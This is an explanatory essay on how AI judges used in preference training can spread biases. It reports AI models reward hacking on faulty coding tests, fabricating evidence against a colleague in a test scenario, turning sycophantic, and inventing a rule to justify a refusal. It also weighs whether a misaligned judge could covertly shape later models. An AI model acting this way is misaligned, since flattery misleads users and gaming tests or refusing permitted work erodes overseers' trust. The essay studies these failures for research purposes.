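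GPT-4 dates from 2023, but its verdicts are still in use. Those in the UltraFeedback dataset helped train the open model Zephyr-7B-β, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a version of the same dataset. Some researchers replace the old labels, but the new ones can also come from a single judge. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) relabelled 89,625 UltraFeedback pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone and treated the new verdicts as correct.

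Benchmarks have relied heavily on OpenAI's models as judges. Li, Sun and colleagues note that researchers commonly used GPT-4 both to write training data and to score AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 among widely deployed production judges, and *PRBench* used o4-mini partly because it was cheap.

This is evidence that a few judges are in common use, but it doesn't measure their market share. There are also many judges to choose from. *Reliability without Validity* tests 21 from nine providers. But judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so spreading the work among more of them will only partly restore the independence of their errors.

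### Whether models are starting to write alike

If companies train their models on verdicts from judges with similar tastes, the models should come to write alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests by converting each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measuring how close the lists were. By this measure, answers from different models were 71 to 82 per cent similar on average. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

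Much of that similarity comes from answering the same prompt. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that responded to one prompt with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, which the first study had treated as a sign of convergence. The first study's pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity.

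In the critics' own data, 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors about time, collected from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, compared time to a river. Neither study collected human answers for comparison, and many people might choose the river too. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so the models can write differently even if they usually don't.

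Both studies looked at models at a single point in time, so they can't show whether models are growing more alike. The signs of convergence come from questions with right answers, where Goel and colleagues and Kim's team both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The studies also don't show that judges cause the similarity. Companies train on much of the same web text, some of which now comes from other companies' models, and this could also make their models alike.

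### The case for a common judge

If every laboratory uses the same judge, their scores are comparable, and a bias that adds the same amount to every model's score doesn't change the ranking. But the comparison is unfair if the bias affects one model's score more than the others'. The Vicuna models were trained on answers from OpenAI's models. Li, Sun and colleagues found that these models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote.

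When many people use the same judge, a known fault also has to be fixed only once. AlpacaEval's second version, for example, greatly reduced the effect of an answer's length on its score for everyone who used the benchmark. Li, Sun and colleagues reduced leakage by using a separate set of examples to adjust a judge's scores, which cut their measure of the judge's bias from 17.8 to 7.3. But somebody must first find the fault by comparing the judge with something that doesn't share it, and a repair doesn't change the models and datasets that the old verdicts have already shaped.

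Human raters may not be independent either. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters working under stress might come to prefer answers that comfort and validate the user. If stressed raters supplied 20 per cent of the labels, and stress made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the share of all labels favouring that answer would rise by 3 percentage points. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't reduce that shift.

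Raters who share an employer and a workload might also err together. Using illustrative numbers, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would be equivalent to about 48 independent raters. Their paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and they say nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

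There is some evidence that people and models share biases. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to err in the same direction on the same topics as the models tested later. The models may have learned those biases from human writing, although the comparison covers only five topics.

In Kohli's tests, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine AI judges. The comparison favours people, because their own majority set the correct answers. Even so, a developer with nine judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.44 would gain less than 0.03 of a vote by adding a tenth. Adding an equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to the judges' could gain a whole vote, if the developer gave that person's opinion enough weight.

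## Whether errors about style affect more than style

If a panel of judges shares a taste for warm prose, the models trained on its verdicts will sound warmer than many readers would like. The tolerant view assumes that the damage ends there. That assumption is doubtful even within style, since OpenAI's models came to mention goblins even in conversations where no reward had favoured it. A more serious question is whether errors about style can also change a model's accuracy or conduct.

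Researchers have studied three ways a judge's errors about style could affect more than style. Training a model to adopt a certain tone could make it less accurate. A model that learns to game harmless tasks could later misbehave in serious ones. A judge's scores could also pass its own traits to the model being trained, even when the answers it scores have nothing to do with those traits.

### Training a model to sound warm

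In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how tone affects accuracy in five models, including GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to make the replies warmer, with more empathy, more validation and less formal language, without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained each model to imitate the new replies.

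The researchers asked the original and the warm models questions with checkable answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, and the warm models did worse on every test.

| Test | Average rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Training models to be warmer raised their error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after allowing for differences between models and tests. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 5.24 points when the user admired the model or deferred to it. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.43-point average.

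The breakfast-van user might write, "I've just lost my job, but I'm sure one commuter in five will buy from me." That message combines emotion with a mistaken belief. On questions with both, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than that of the original models.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn to link warmth with agreeableness from human writing, because people who want to seem warm often soften hard truths. Human raters may strengthen this link by rewarding warmth over correctness. Training a model to be warm would also make it more agreeable, much as rewarding the word "python" in the arithmetic experiments also strengthened the model's tendency to invent results.

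The warm models still did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who relied on those standard tests alone would have concluded that the new tone was harmless.

The study's best evidence that errors about style can affect style alone comes from a control experiment. The researchers rewrote the same conversations in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained three of the models on them. The changes in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, so changing a model's tone doesn't have to make it less accurate. A judge that overrates bluntness might therefore do no harm to accuracy, even though overrating warmth might lead a model to get more medical questions wrong.

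These models learned by imitation, without a judge's verdicts, so we can't infer from the study how strong a judge's bias toward warmth would have to be to cause the same loss. Commercial training can also reward accuracy and tone together, as the breakfast-van rubric does. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend trying this but leave open whether it would preserve both. They also found that simply instructing three of the models to be warm reduced accuracy, although the effect was smaller and less consistent. That suggests the models already associated warmth with agreement before anyone trained them on tone.

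### Gaming harmless tasks

A model that adds a stock remark about challenges because the judge gives marks for it is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the work. The remark is trivial, but a model that learns to cheat on trivial tasks might learn to cheat more generally.

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) tested this by training models on demonstrations of reward hacking in low-stakes tasks. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the models went on to hack rewards in new settings and, in some cases, to misbehave in broader ways, though serious misconduct spread less reliably than reward hacking did.

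Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar spread when a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, although their tasks were programming problems. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 problems with faulty tests that honest solutions would fail, along with hints about how to cheat. They also made a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed. Most training runs lasted only 24 steps, but by the end, the models that had discovered cheating did it nearly every time.

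The researchers then looked for misconduct outside programming. In one scenario, the model was an assistant at a trading firm and could expand its own role by fabricating evidence against a human colleague. Misconduct across the tests rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

The wording of the training instructions made a large difference. When the instructions described reward hacking as acceptable in this case, the models still learned to cheat, but in other situations they behaved about as well as models that hadn't learned to cheat. This remedy may not be dependable, since Jose and Stastny cite another team's replication that found no measurable benefit.

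Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of reward hacking before it learned to do it. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to reward hack, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't seen the documents. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and misconduct. The model's stated opinion of reward hacking was therefore a poor guide to how learning it would affect the model's behavior.

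If the association holds, a trick on a style task is more dangerous the more it resembles cheating. Opening with a compliment that happens to please the judge barely resembles cheating, but inventing a rule to justify a refusal, as one policy described earlier did, resembles it much more.

Even a habit that doesn't resemble cheating may cause wider misalignment. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. Nothing in the data was harmful, yet the resulting model gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time on a standard set of questions. Training on popular tastes, expressed just as forcefully, led to notably fewer misaligned answers. Woodruff chose unpopular tastes because models made misaligned by other kinds of training tended to express them.

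One commenter objected that the model might have learned to say unpopular things rather than harmful ones, since accordion polka remixes and the flat-Earth theory are both unpopular. The data were also unusually one-sided, because every example expressed an unpopular taste. Training a policy on a judge's verdicts, by contrast, mixes the judge's odd preferences with many sensible ones.

### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

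Warm phrases and odd tastes are at least visible in the training data, but in subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that show no sign of it. Earlier experiments found that a model fine-tuned on another model's number sequences could pick up that model's traits. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge's scores could also pass on its traits when the policy learns only from its own writing.

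Their policies were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.17. The judge was a copy of the same model that the researchers had given a favourite animal, either through an instruction (such as "You love elephants") or through fine-tuning. Each list's score was the log probability that the judge would have written it. The policy trained on these scores for 80 steps of GRPO, in groups of eight lists. It received no text from the judge, and any list that broke the rules, for example by including the animal's name, got the lowest score in its group.

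Training changes a policy in many ways unrelated to animals, so Kim and Choi ran each experiment in pairs. Both runs started from the same policy with the same prompts, but one judge favoured, say, sloths and the other lemurs. The researchers then measured each policy's margin, the logarithm of the probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 sentences about preferences. They defined the transfer as

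S = ½ × (change in margin under the sloth judge − change in margin under the lemur judge)

Suppose the margin rises by 0.10 with the sloth judge and by 0.03 with the lemur judge. S is then 0.035, and the ratio of the two names' probabilities differs between the runs by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or about 1.07. If the lemur run left the two names equally likely, the sloth run would favour "sloth" by about 51.7 to 48.3.

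The design had 48 settings, which combined two policies, two ways of giving the judge its favourite, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two settings because the policy too rarely wrote valid lists. They detected transfer in 17 of the other 46, at a false-discovery rate of 5 per cent, so about one in twenty of these findings could be false. In all 17, the shift was toward the judge's animal, and six of them used only numbers. The factor of 1.07 is close to the average for these 17 settings, whose factors ranged from about 1.02 to 1.18. In the remaining 29 settings, the effect may be absent or too small to detect.

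#### How a number can carry a preference

The judges' favourite animals affected which lists they scored highly. Judges of invented words preferred words that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges of numbers leaned toward larger or smaller ones depending on the animal. Those preferences matter because an update that makes one list more likely also slightly changes the probability of everything else the network can write, including the names of animals. For a single step, roughly,

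change in margin ≈ learning rate × sum of (advantage × k)

where k measures how much a list's probability rises when the policy moves slightly toward preferring the animal. The trait passes to the policy if the lists with high advantages also tend to have a high k. This is the same kind of covariance that determines whether a visible habit grows.

Kim and Choi tested the cause directly in two settings. They had both judges score every list, then removed only the part of the reward on which the judges differed. The transfer disappeared, although the policy changed as much overall as before.

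Calling the transferred trait a "preference" may overstate what the judge passes on. In six settings, the researchers compared instructions to love the animal, instructions to hate it, and instructions that only mentioned having read about it. The trait transferred in five settings with the love instruction, three with the hate instruction and two with the neutral one. Much of the effect seems to come from naming the animal in the instruction.

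The change also seldom affected the policy's answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 settings and counted how often the policy chose each animal. They saw a shift in only two settings, and both shifts are doubtful once we account for the number of tests.

#### Other judges and less innocent traits

| Judge | Trait | Settings tested | Settings with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the policy | Favourite animal | 46 | 17 |
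| Small model from the other family | Favourite animal | 46 | 0 |
| 8-billion-parameter model from either family | Favourite animal | 16 | 0 |
| Copy of the policy | Rude, harsh or persuasive manner | 12 | 6, two of them in the opposite direction |

Judges from the other model family also scored lists differently depending on their favourite animal. But they favoured different lists than the policy's own copy did, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer. The same was true of the larger judges, even those from the policy's own family. Kim and Choi could have missed a small effect, but across all 46 settings the effect was clearly stronger when the judge was a copy of the policy.

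For the tests of undesirable traits, the researchers instructed one judge to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the paired judge to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The policy still wrote only invented words and numbers. By the end of training, the researchers could establish a change in six of 12 settings, but in two of those six the policy had moved away from the trait its judge was told to love.

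In some settings, the change also affected the probabilities of the policy's answers to questions about its own style. For example, a judge that preferred harshness made the Qwen policy more likely to describe itself as harsh. But the answers the policy would choose shifted toward the judge's preference by at most one percentage point. The researchers asked the model to describe its manner and didn't check whether it was harsher to users.

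The scoring method also differs from ordinary judging. The experiments scored an answer by how likely the judge would have been to write it, while a judge of business advice usually checks an answer against criteria. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference in two settings, so the effect doesn't depend on very precise scores. But none of the experiments used a judge with a rubric, and it isn't clear that a preference for sloths would affect the ranking if the judge had to decide which comment identifies the weak forecast.

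### Why some habits stay contained

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If deliberate character training doesn't carry over to other situations, the effects of an accidental bias in a judge of tone might not either.

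This is some of the best evidence for containment, because it comes from a company with a strong interest in making traits spread. But it isn't conclusive, because the traits developers want may be harder to spread than the ones they don't want. Jose and Stastny found a possible reason in a separate experiment, where they used invented documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical stances. Models that later learned to hack adopted those stances, but the documents couldn't break the existing association between hacking and misconduct. A habit may therefore spread easily only when the model already associates it with something else, as it seems to associate warmth with agreement.

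Models also differ in how far a trained habit spreads. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward good traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. GPT-OSS-20B improved in areas outside its training, on general tests of alignment, and when prompts pushed it toward a bad persona. The effects in other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien think their training data may not have been good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Given these results, a developer can't predict from one model how far a habit will spread in another.

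Poor generalisation is also a problem for the tolerant view. If character training works only in narrow contexts, a model trained to stop flattering people about business plans may still flatter them about wedding speeches.

### If the judge itself is misaligned

A misaligned judge would have aims its developer didn't intend, and it might favour answers that serve those aims. One could argue that it is still safe for grading tone, since little depends on any one verdict.

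Experiments have shown that a policy can learn a judge's preferences even when they appear in no rubric, as it did with the bias toward self-praise that Wang and colleagues planted. A judge that preferred harsh answers could make a policy harsh in the same way. This ordinary route is much stronger than the subliminal one, but a developer can find the harsh sentences it leaves in the answers.

The subliminal experiments show that a preference can also reach the policy when nothing in its writing reveals it. So far, researchers have detected this in reinforcement learning only with small models, simple preferences and a judge copied from the policy. The nearest commercial parallels are DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2, which graded their own answers. But when a model grades itself, any unwanted trait in the judge is already in the policy. The scores might preserve that trait despite other training meant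 to remove it, but this is conjecture.

A judge from another company would avoid the copied-model arrangement, and no transfer was detected in these experiments without that arrangement. But it wouldn't help with preferences that both companies' models share, such as a preference for headings and bullet points.

It is also only a conjecture that a misaligned judge could deliberately use near-ties in style to shape the next model. *Unexploitable search* guards against a hidden pattern that comes from a model that writes answers, not one that grades them. Kim and Choi told their judges to love an animal or a manner, but did not tell them to pass that love on. Even these simple traits sometimes moved the policy in the wrong direction, and an aim such as gaining influence is far more complicated.

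Kim and Choi suggest checking a judge before training begins. The developer names to the judge a disposition and its opposite, such as rude and polite, and has it score samples of the policy's writing under each. The developer then calculates whether the difference in scores would push the policy toward the disposition. In the tests of rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the three settings with the weakest predicted push showed no transfer at any stage. The check covers only the dispositions the developer thinks to name.

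## Where rewarding helpfulness becomes rewarding sycophancy

The breakfast-van rubric gives encouragement the smallest of its four weights, but a judge that marks it too generously can still reward harmful praise. A user who is told that a weak plan is strong may borrow money to carry it out. Agreement and praise are therefore a hard case for the premise that each error does little harm.

### What counts as sycophancy

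As Shapira and colleagues point out, a sycophantic reply affirms or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment, whether the user states a mistaken belief or only implies it. For example, someone who asks how many staff it takes to serve breakfast to one passenger in five implies, without stating it, that one in five will buy breakfast. An assistant that simply answers "three" has accepted that figure.

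Accepting a false figure is factual sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term social sycophancy for affirming the user's actions, perspectives or self-image. A model can do this while rejecting what the user literally said, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

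Social sycophancy is harder to measure because there is often no fact to check, so Cheng and colleagues compared models' judgments with people's. They selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In each case, the community had decided that the writer was at fault. Eleven AI models affirmed the writer's actions in 51 per cent of these cases on average.

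Courtesy is different from sycophancy, because thanking someone for a clear plan doesn't endorse the plan's forecast. Encouragement is also fine if the praise is true. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots that were high or low in sycophancy. The two kinds of chatbot differed by 2.17 standard deviations on uncritical agreement but only 0.46 on excitement, so an excited tone alone is a weak sign of sycophancy.

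Agreement can also be justified. *BASIL* (2025) notes that a model that changes its answer after a user objects may be responding rationally to new evidence. If the van's owner replies, "I sold breakfast there for a month, and one passenger in five did buy it", the assistant should change its answer, but not if the owner only repeats the forecast more firmly. Meta's *From Preference Data to Personalization* therefore labels each claim before scoring a reply, and counts agreement as a fault only where the claim needed correction or qualification.

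One way to detect sycophancy is to give a model the same story about the user and about a third party, and compare its assessments. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) gives the example of a juror who recognises the defendant as someone they disliked at college. A model called the juror's actions unethical when the juror was a third party, but softened that judgment when the juror was the user. Models in the study sometimes softened their criticism, but more often they withheld it. An AI judge looking for flattering sentences would miss most of this sycophancy, because the fault lies in what the reply leaves out.

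### Six replies to one business plan

Suppose 1,000 passengers use the station each morning, and the assistant could give any of six replies. The table shows each reply's score under two rubrics. The general rubric covers only whether a reply gives a concrete next step (3), is clear (2) and is encouraging (1). The full rubric adds the criterion for naming the weak forecast (4).

| Reply | Treatment of the forecast | General rubric | Full rubric |
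|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The plan is clear and the menu suits the site. One passenger in five is far too many to count on, so hire a van for a fortnight before you buy one." | Corrects it | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2. "Lovely plan! One in five may be a touch optimistic, but you'll soon find out." | Plays down the problem | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3. "Lovely plan! Apply for your trading licence now, because approval can take weeks." | Leaves it out | 1.0 | 0.6 |
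| 4. "Lovely plan! One in five means 200 breakfasts a morning, so order a griddle that can cope." | Builds on it | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5. "Lovely plan! One in five is realistic for a station this busy, so book your pitch for a year." | Endorses it | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 6. "You have a gift for business that most people never develop. Buy the van today." | Flatters the user instead | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Reply 1 is kind and accurate. Sycophancy begins with reply 2, which mentions the problem but makes it sound trivial.

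With the general rubric, the judge gives full marks to every reply except reply 2, which at least hints at the problem, so it registers no fault from reply 3 onward. With the full rubric, it detects that reply 3 leaves out the forecast, but nothing beyond that. Replies that ignore the figure, plan around it or call it realistic all earn 0.6, because the rubric rewards naming a fault but deducts nothing for endorsing one. A criterion with a negative weight would fix this, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that less than 9 per cent of the weight in their rubrics rewarded avoiding faults.

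Reply 4 may be the hardest to catch. Its arithmetic is right and its advice is specific, so a judge would have to ask whether 200 breakfasts is believable. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, describes the same fault in models that accept the client's version of events and then use sound legal knowledge to support it. An evaluator who sees only the client's side can't tell whether the model tested that version, since the advice sounds helpful either way. *DLawBench* solves this by scoring advice against the court record, but a judge of business plans rarely has an equivalent.

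### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of this fault in a commercial product began with a routine update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in April 2025. OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines the promising ones into a single model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

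Each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial alone. Using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal made sense because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on newer signals, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change moves 15 per cent of the total weight to the newer signals, the honest reply still scores 0.11 higher overall. If three such changes move 45 per cent, the flattering reply scores 0.07 higher.

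OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some of them were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

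The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model's behaviour was a problem. It flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that OpenAI published that week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

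The new signal came from users' clicks rather than an AI judge, so the case doesn't show that AI judges prefer flattery. An AI judge can also be told to mark flattery down, as in Moonshot's rubric for Kimi K2, which penalizes opening compliments. A thumbs-up button records only what the user liked. But a judge that learns to predict users' approval can fail in the same way. If training rewards responses that users like immediately, and the final test measures the same thing, flattery improves both scores. The episode also shows that people testing a model can mistake a fault of judgment for a matter of tone.

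OpenAI added that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta researchers later found a broad effect in a controlled test of 14 models. Placing a paragraph about the user directly before the user's question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A developer who tests a model only without information about the user would miss this increase.

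### How often the reward favours agreement

Reward models often score replies that repeat a user's mistake above replies that correct it. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

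The reward model scored corrections higher on the remaining 60 to 70 per cent of prompts, so a developer who looked only at the overall result could conclude that it favoured the truth. But training acts on each prompt separately. Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by which kind of reply the reward favoured, then sampled several answers to each from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the chosen one sycophantic more often where the reward favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction, as the covariance result predicts.

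They also derived the smallest correction that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. The developer subtracts a penalty whenever a reply endorses a false belief:

penalty = (1 ÷ β) × ln(average weight of agreeing replies ÷ average weight of correcting replies)

As before, a reply's weight is e^(β × reward), and the penalty is zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose replies that endorse the sales forecast get the same rewards as answers with the flourish in the earlier example, which are usually a little lower than the alternative's but occasionally much higher. The penalty is then zero at β = 1 but 0.25 at β = 20. A developer who compared only average rewards would have set no penalty.

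Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't test it in training. They cite earlier work in which subtracting a score for agreement reduced sycophancy when a model chose among several answers. The penalty needs a detector that can identify both that the user's belief is false and that the reply agrees with it. Agreement would be easy to detect in reply 5 but harder in reply 4, which never says that one in five is correct. If the detector is itself an AI judge, the policy may learn to exploit its errors too.

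#### Rubrics that reward agreement

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by models, which might avoid human raters' biases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* gives a reason for caution. The Meta researchers picked 20 values from a set of 3,602, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

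The researchers trained one copy of a small model on each rubric and another on a rubric for the opposite value. For all 20 values, the copy whose rubric emphasised the value showed more inappropriate agreement than the other.

| Training step | Average gap in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The largest final gap, for supportiveness, was 5.98 points. These effects are modest, and part of each gap comes from the opposite rubric making the model less agreeable. Compared with a judge with no particular value to promote, the 20 rubrics raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points. The researchers had also looked for values that would show the effect. When they chose 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions, so a rubric for an ordinary virtue doesn't always reward sycophancy.

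Human votes weren't uniformly sycophantic either. In three sets of human comparisons, voters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Often the preference was strongest where agreement was appropriate. The exceptions depended on who was voting. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while people recruited from five countries for the Community Alignment dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

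AI judges can recognise sycophancy when a developer asks them to. The Meta researchers' grader was a language model that assessed whether each of the user's claims was sound before it classified the reply. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92 per cent of 299 examples. A judge that rewards reply 4 may therefore be able to detect its sycophancy, but the judge's rubric for helpfulness gives sycophancy no weight.

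### Whether sycophancy begins before preference training

Shapira and colleagues' penalty guarantees only that preference training won't make a model more sycophantic. That guarantee is weak if the model was sycophantic before this training began, and in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) conclude that models usually are by then. They tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training.

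| Sign of sycophancy | Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer under pressure | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
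| Validates or avoids challenging the user | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model's score before preference training was at least 92 per cent of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The 92 per cent figure somewhat understates what preference training can add. It is the ratio of Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions before preference training (84.8 per cent) to its agreement afterwards (92.0 per cent). A model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50 per cent on that test. Measured from that baseline, the fine-tuned model already had 83 per cent of the later model's bias, so the main conclusion still holds for these models.

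Yang and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each set of training data activated it. Fine-tuning data and preference data activated it about equally per example, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data activated the pattern more than the rejected ones. By this measure, preference training favoured sycophancy but contributed much less to it than fine-tuning.

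Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. A model may defer to a claim that comes with the question, or it may give an answer and then abandon it when the user objects. The researchers tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They measured how far a claim moved a model with

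push = lead before the claim − lead after it

where the lead is the logarithm of how many times more probable the model finds its own answer than the one the user suggests. Suppose a claim reduces one model's lead from 3 to 1, and another's from 1 to −1. Only the second model changes its answer, but the push is 2 in both cases. A test that counts changed answers would call the first model resistant when it had merely started out more certain.

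By this measure, every model that had only been pre-trained already deferred to claims. These models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training made models much firmer in their answers but mostly kept that ranking of sources.

The tendency to give way in conversation developed mainly after pre-training. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models mostly kept their correct answers. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often, even on the questions where it had been most certain. The tendency was already present after fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

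#### Whether AI judges shaped the fine-tuning data

These models could have picked up a judge's taste before their own preference training began. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models wrote a sizeable share of the fine-tuning data, and that those models had already gone through preference training. Sycophancy that seems to start with fine-tuning could therefore come from another company's preference data, whether the judges were people or AI.

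An AI judge's errors can reach a model through its fine-tuning data. Moonshot used an AI judge to select fine-tuning examples for Kimi K2, and references to goblins spread from one OpenAI model to the next through fine-tuning data. But neither study of training stages traces the sycophancy to an AI judge. In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues found that a separate set of human preference data activated the sycophancy pattern less than the models' fine-tuning and preference data did. That is consistent with an influence from commercial models, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

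The deference that Yao and colleagues found in pre-trained models probably comes from human writing rather than from AI judges, since that writing contains many examples of people deferring to someone who sounds sure or has the right credentials. To measure how much deference a judge adds, researchers could collect several answers to each prompt, fine-tune one copy of a model on the judge's choices and another on random choices, and compare the two.

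### What sycophantic answers do to people

A single sycophantic conversation can change how people see a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict where others had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model over eight turns.

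| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying its supposed source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
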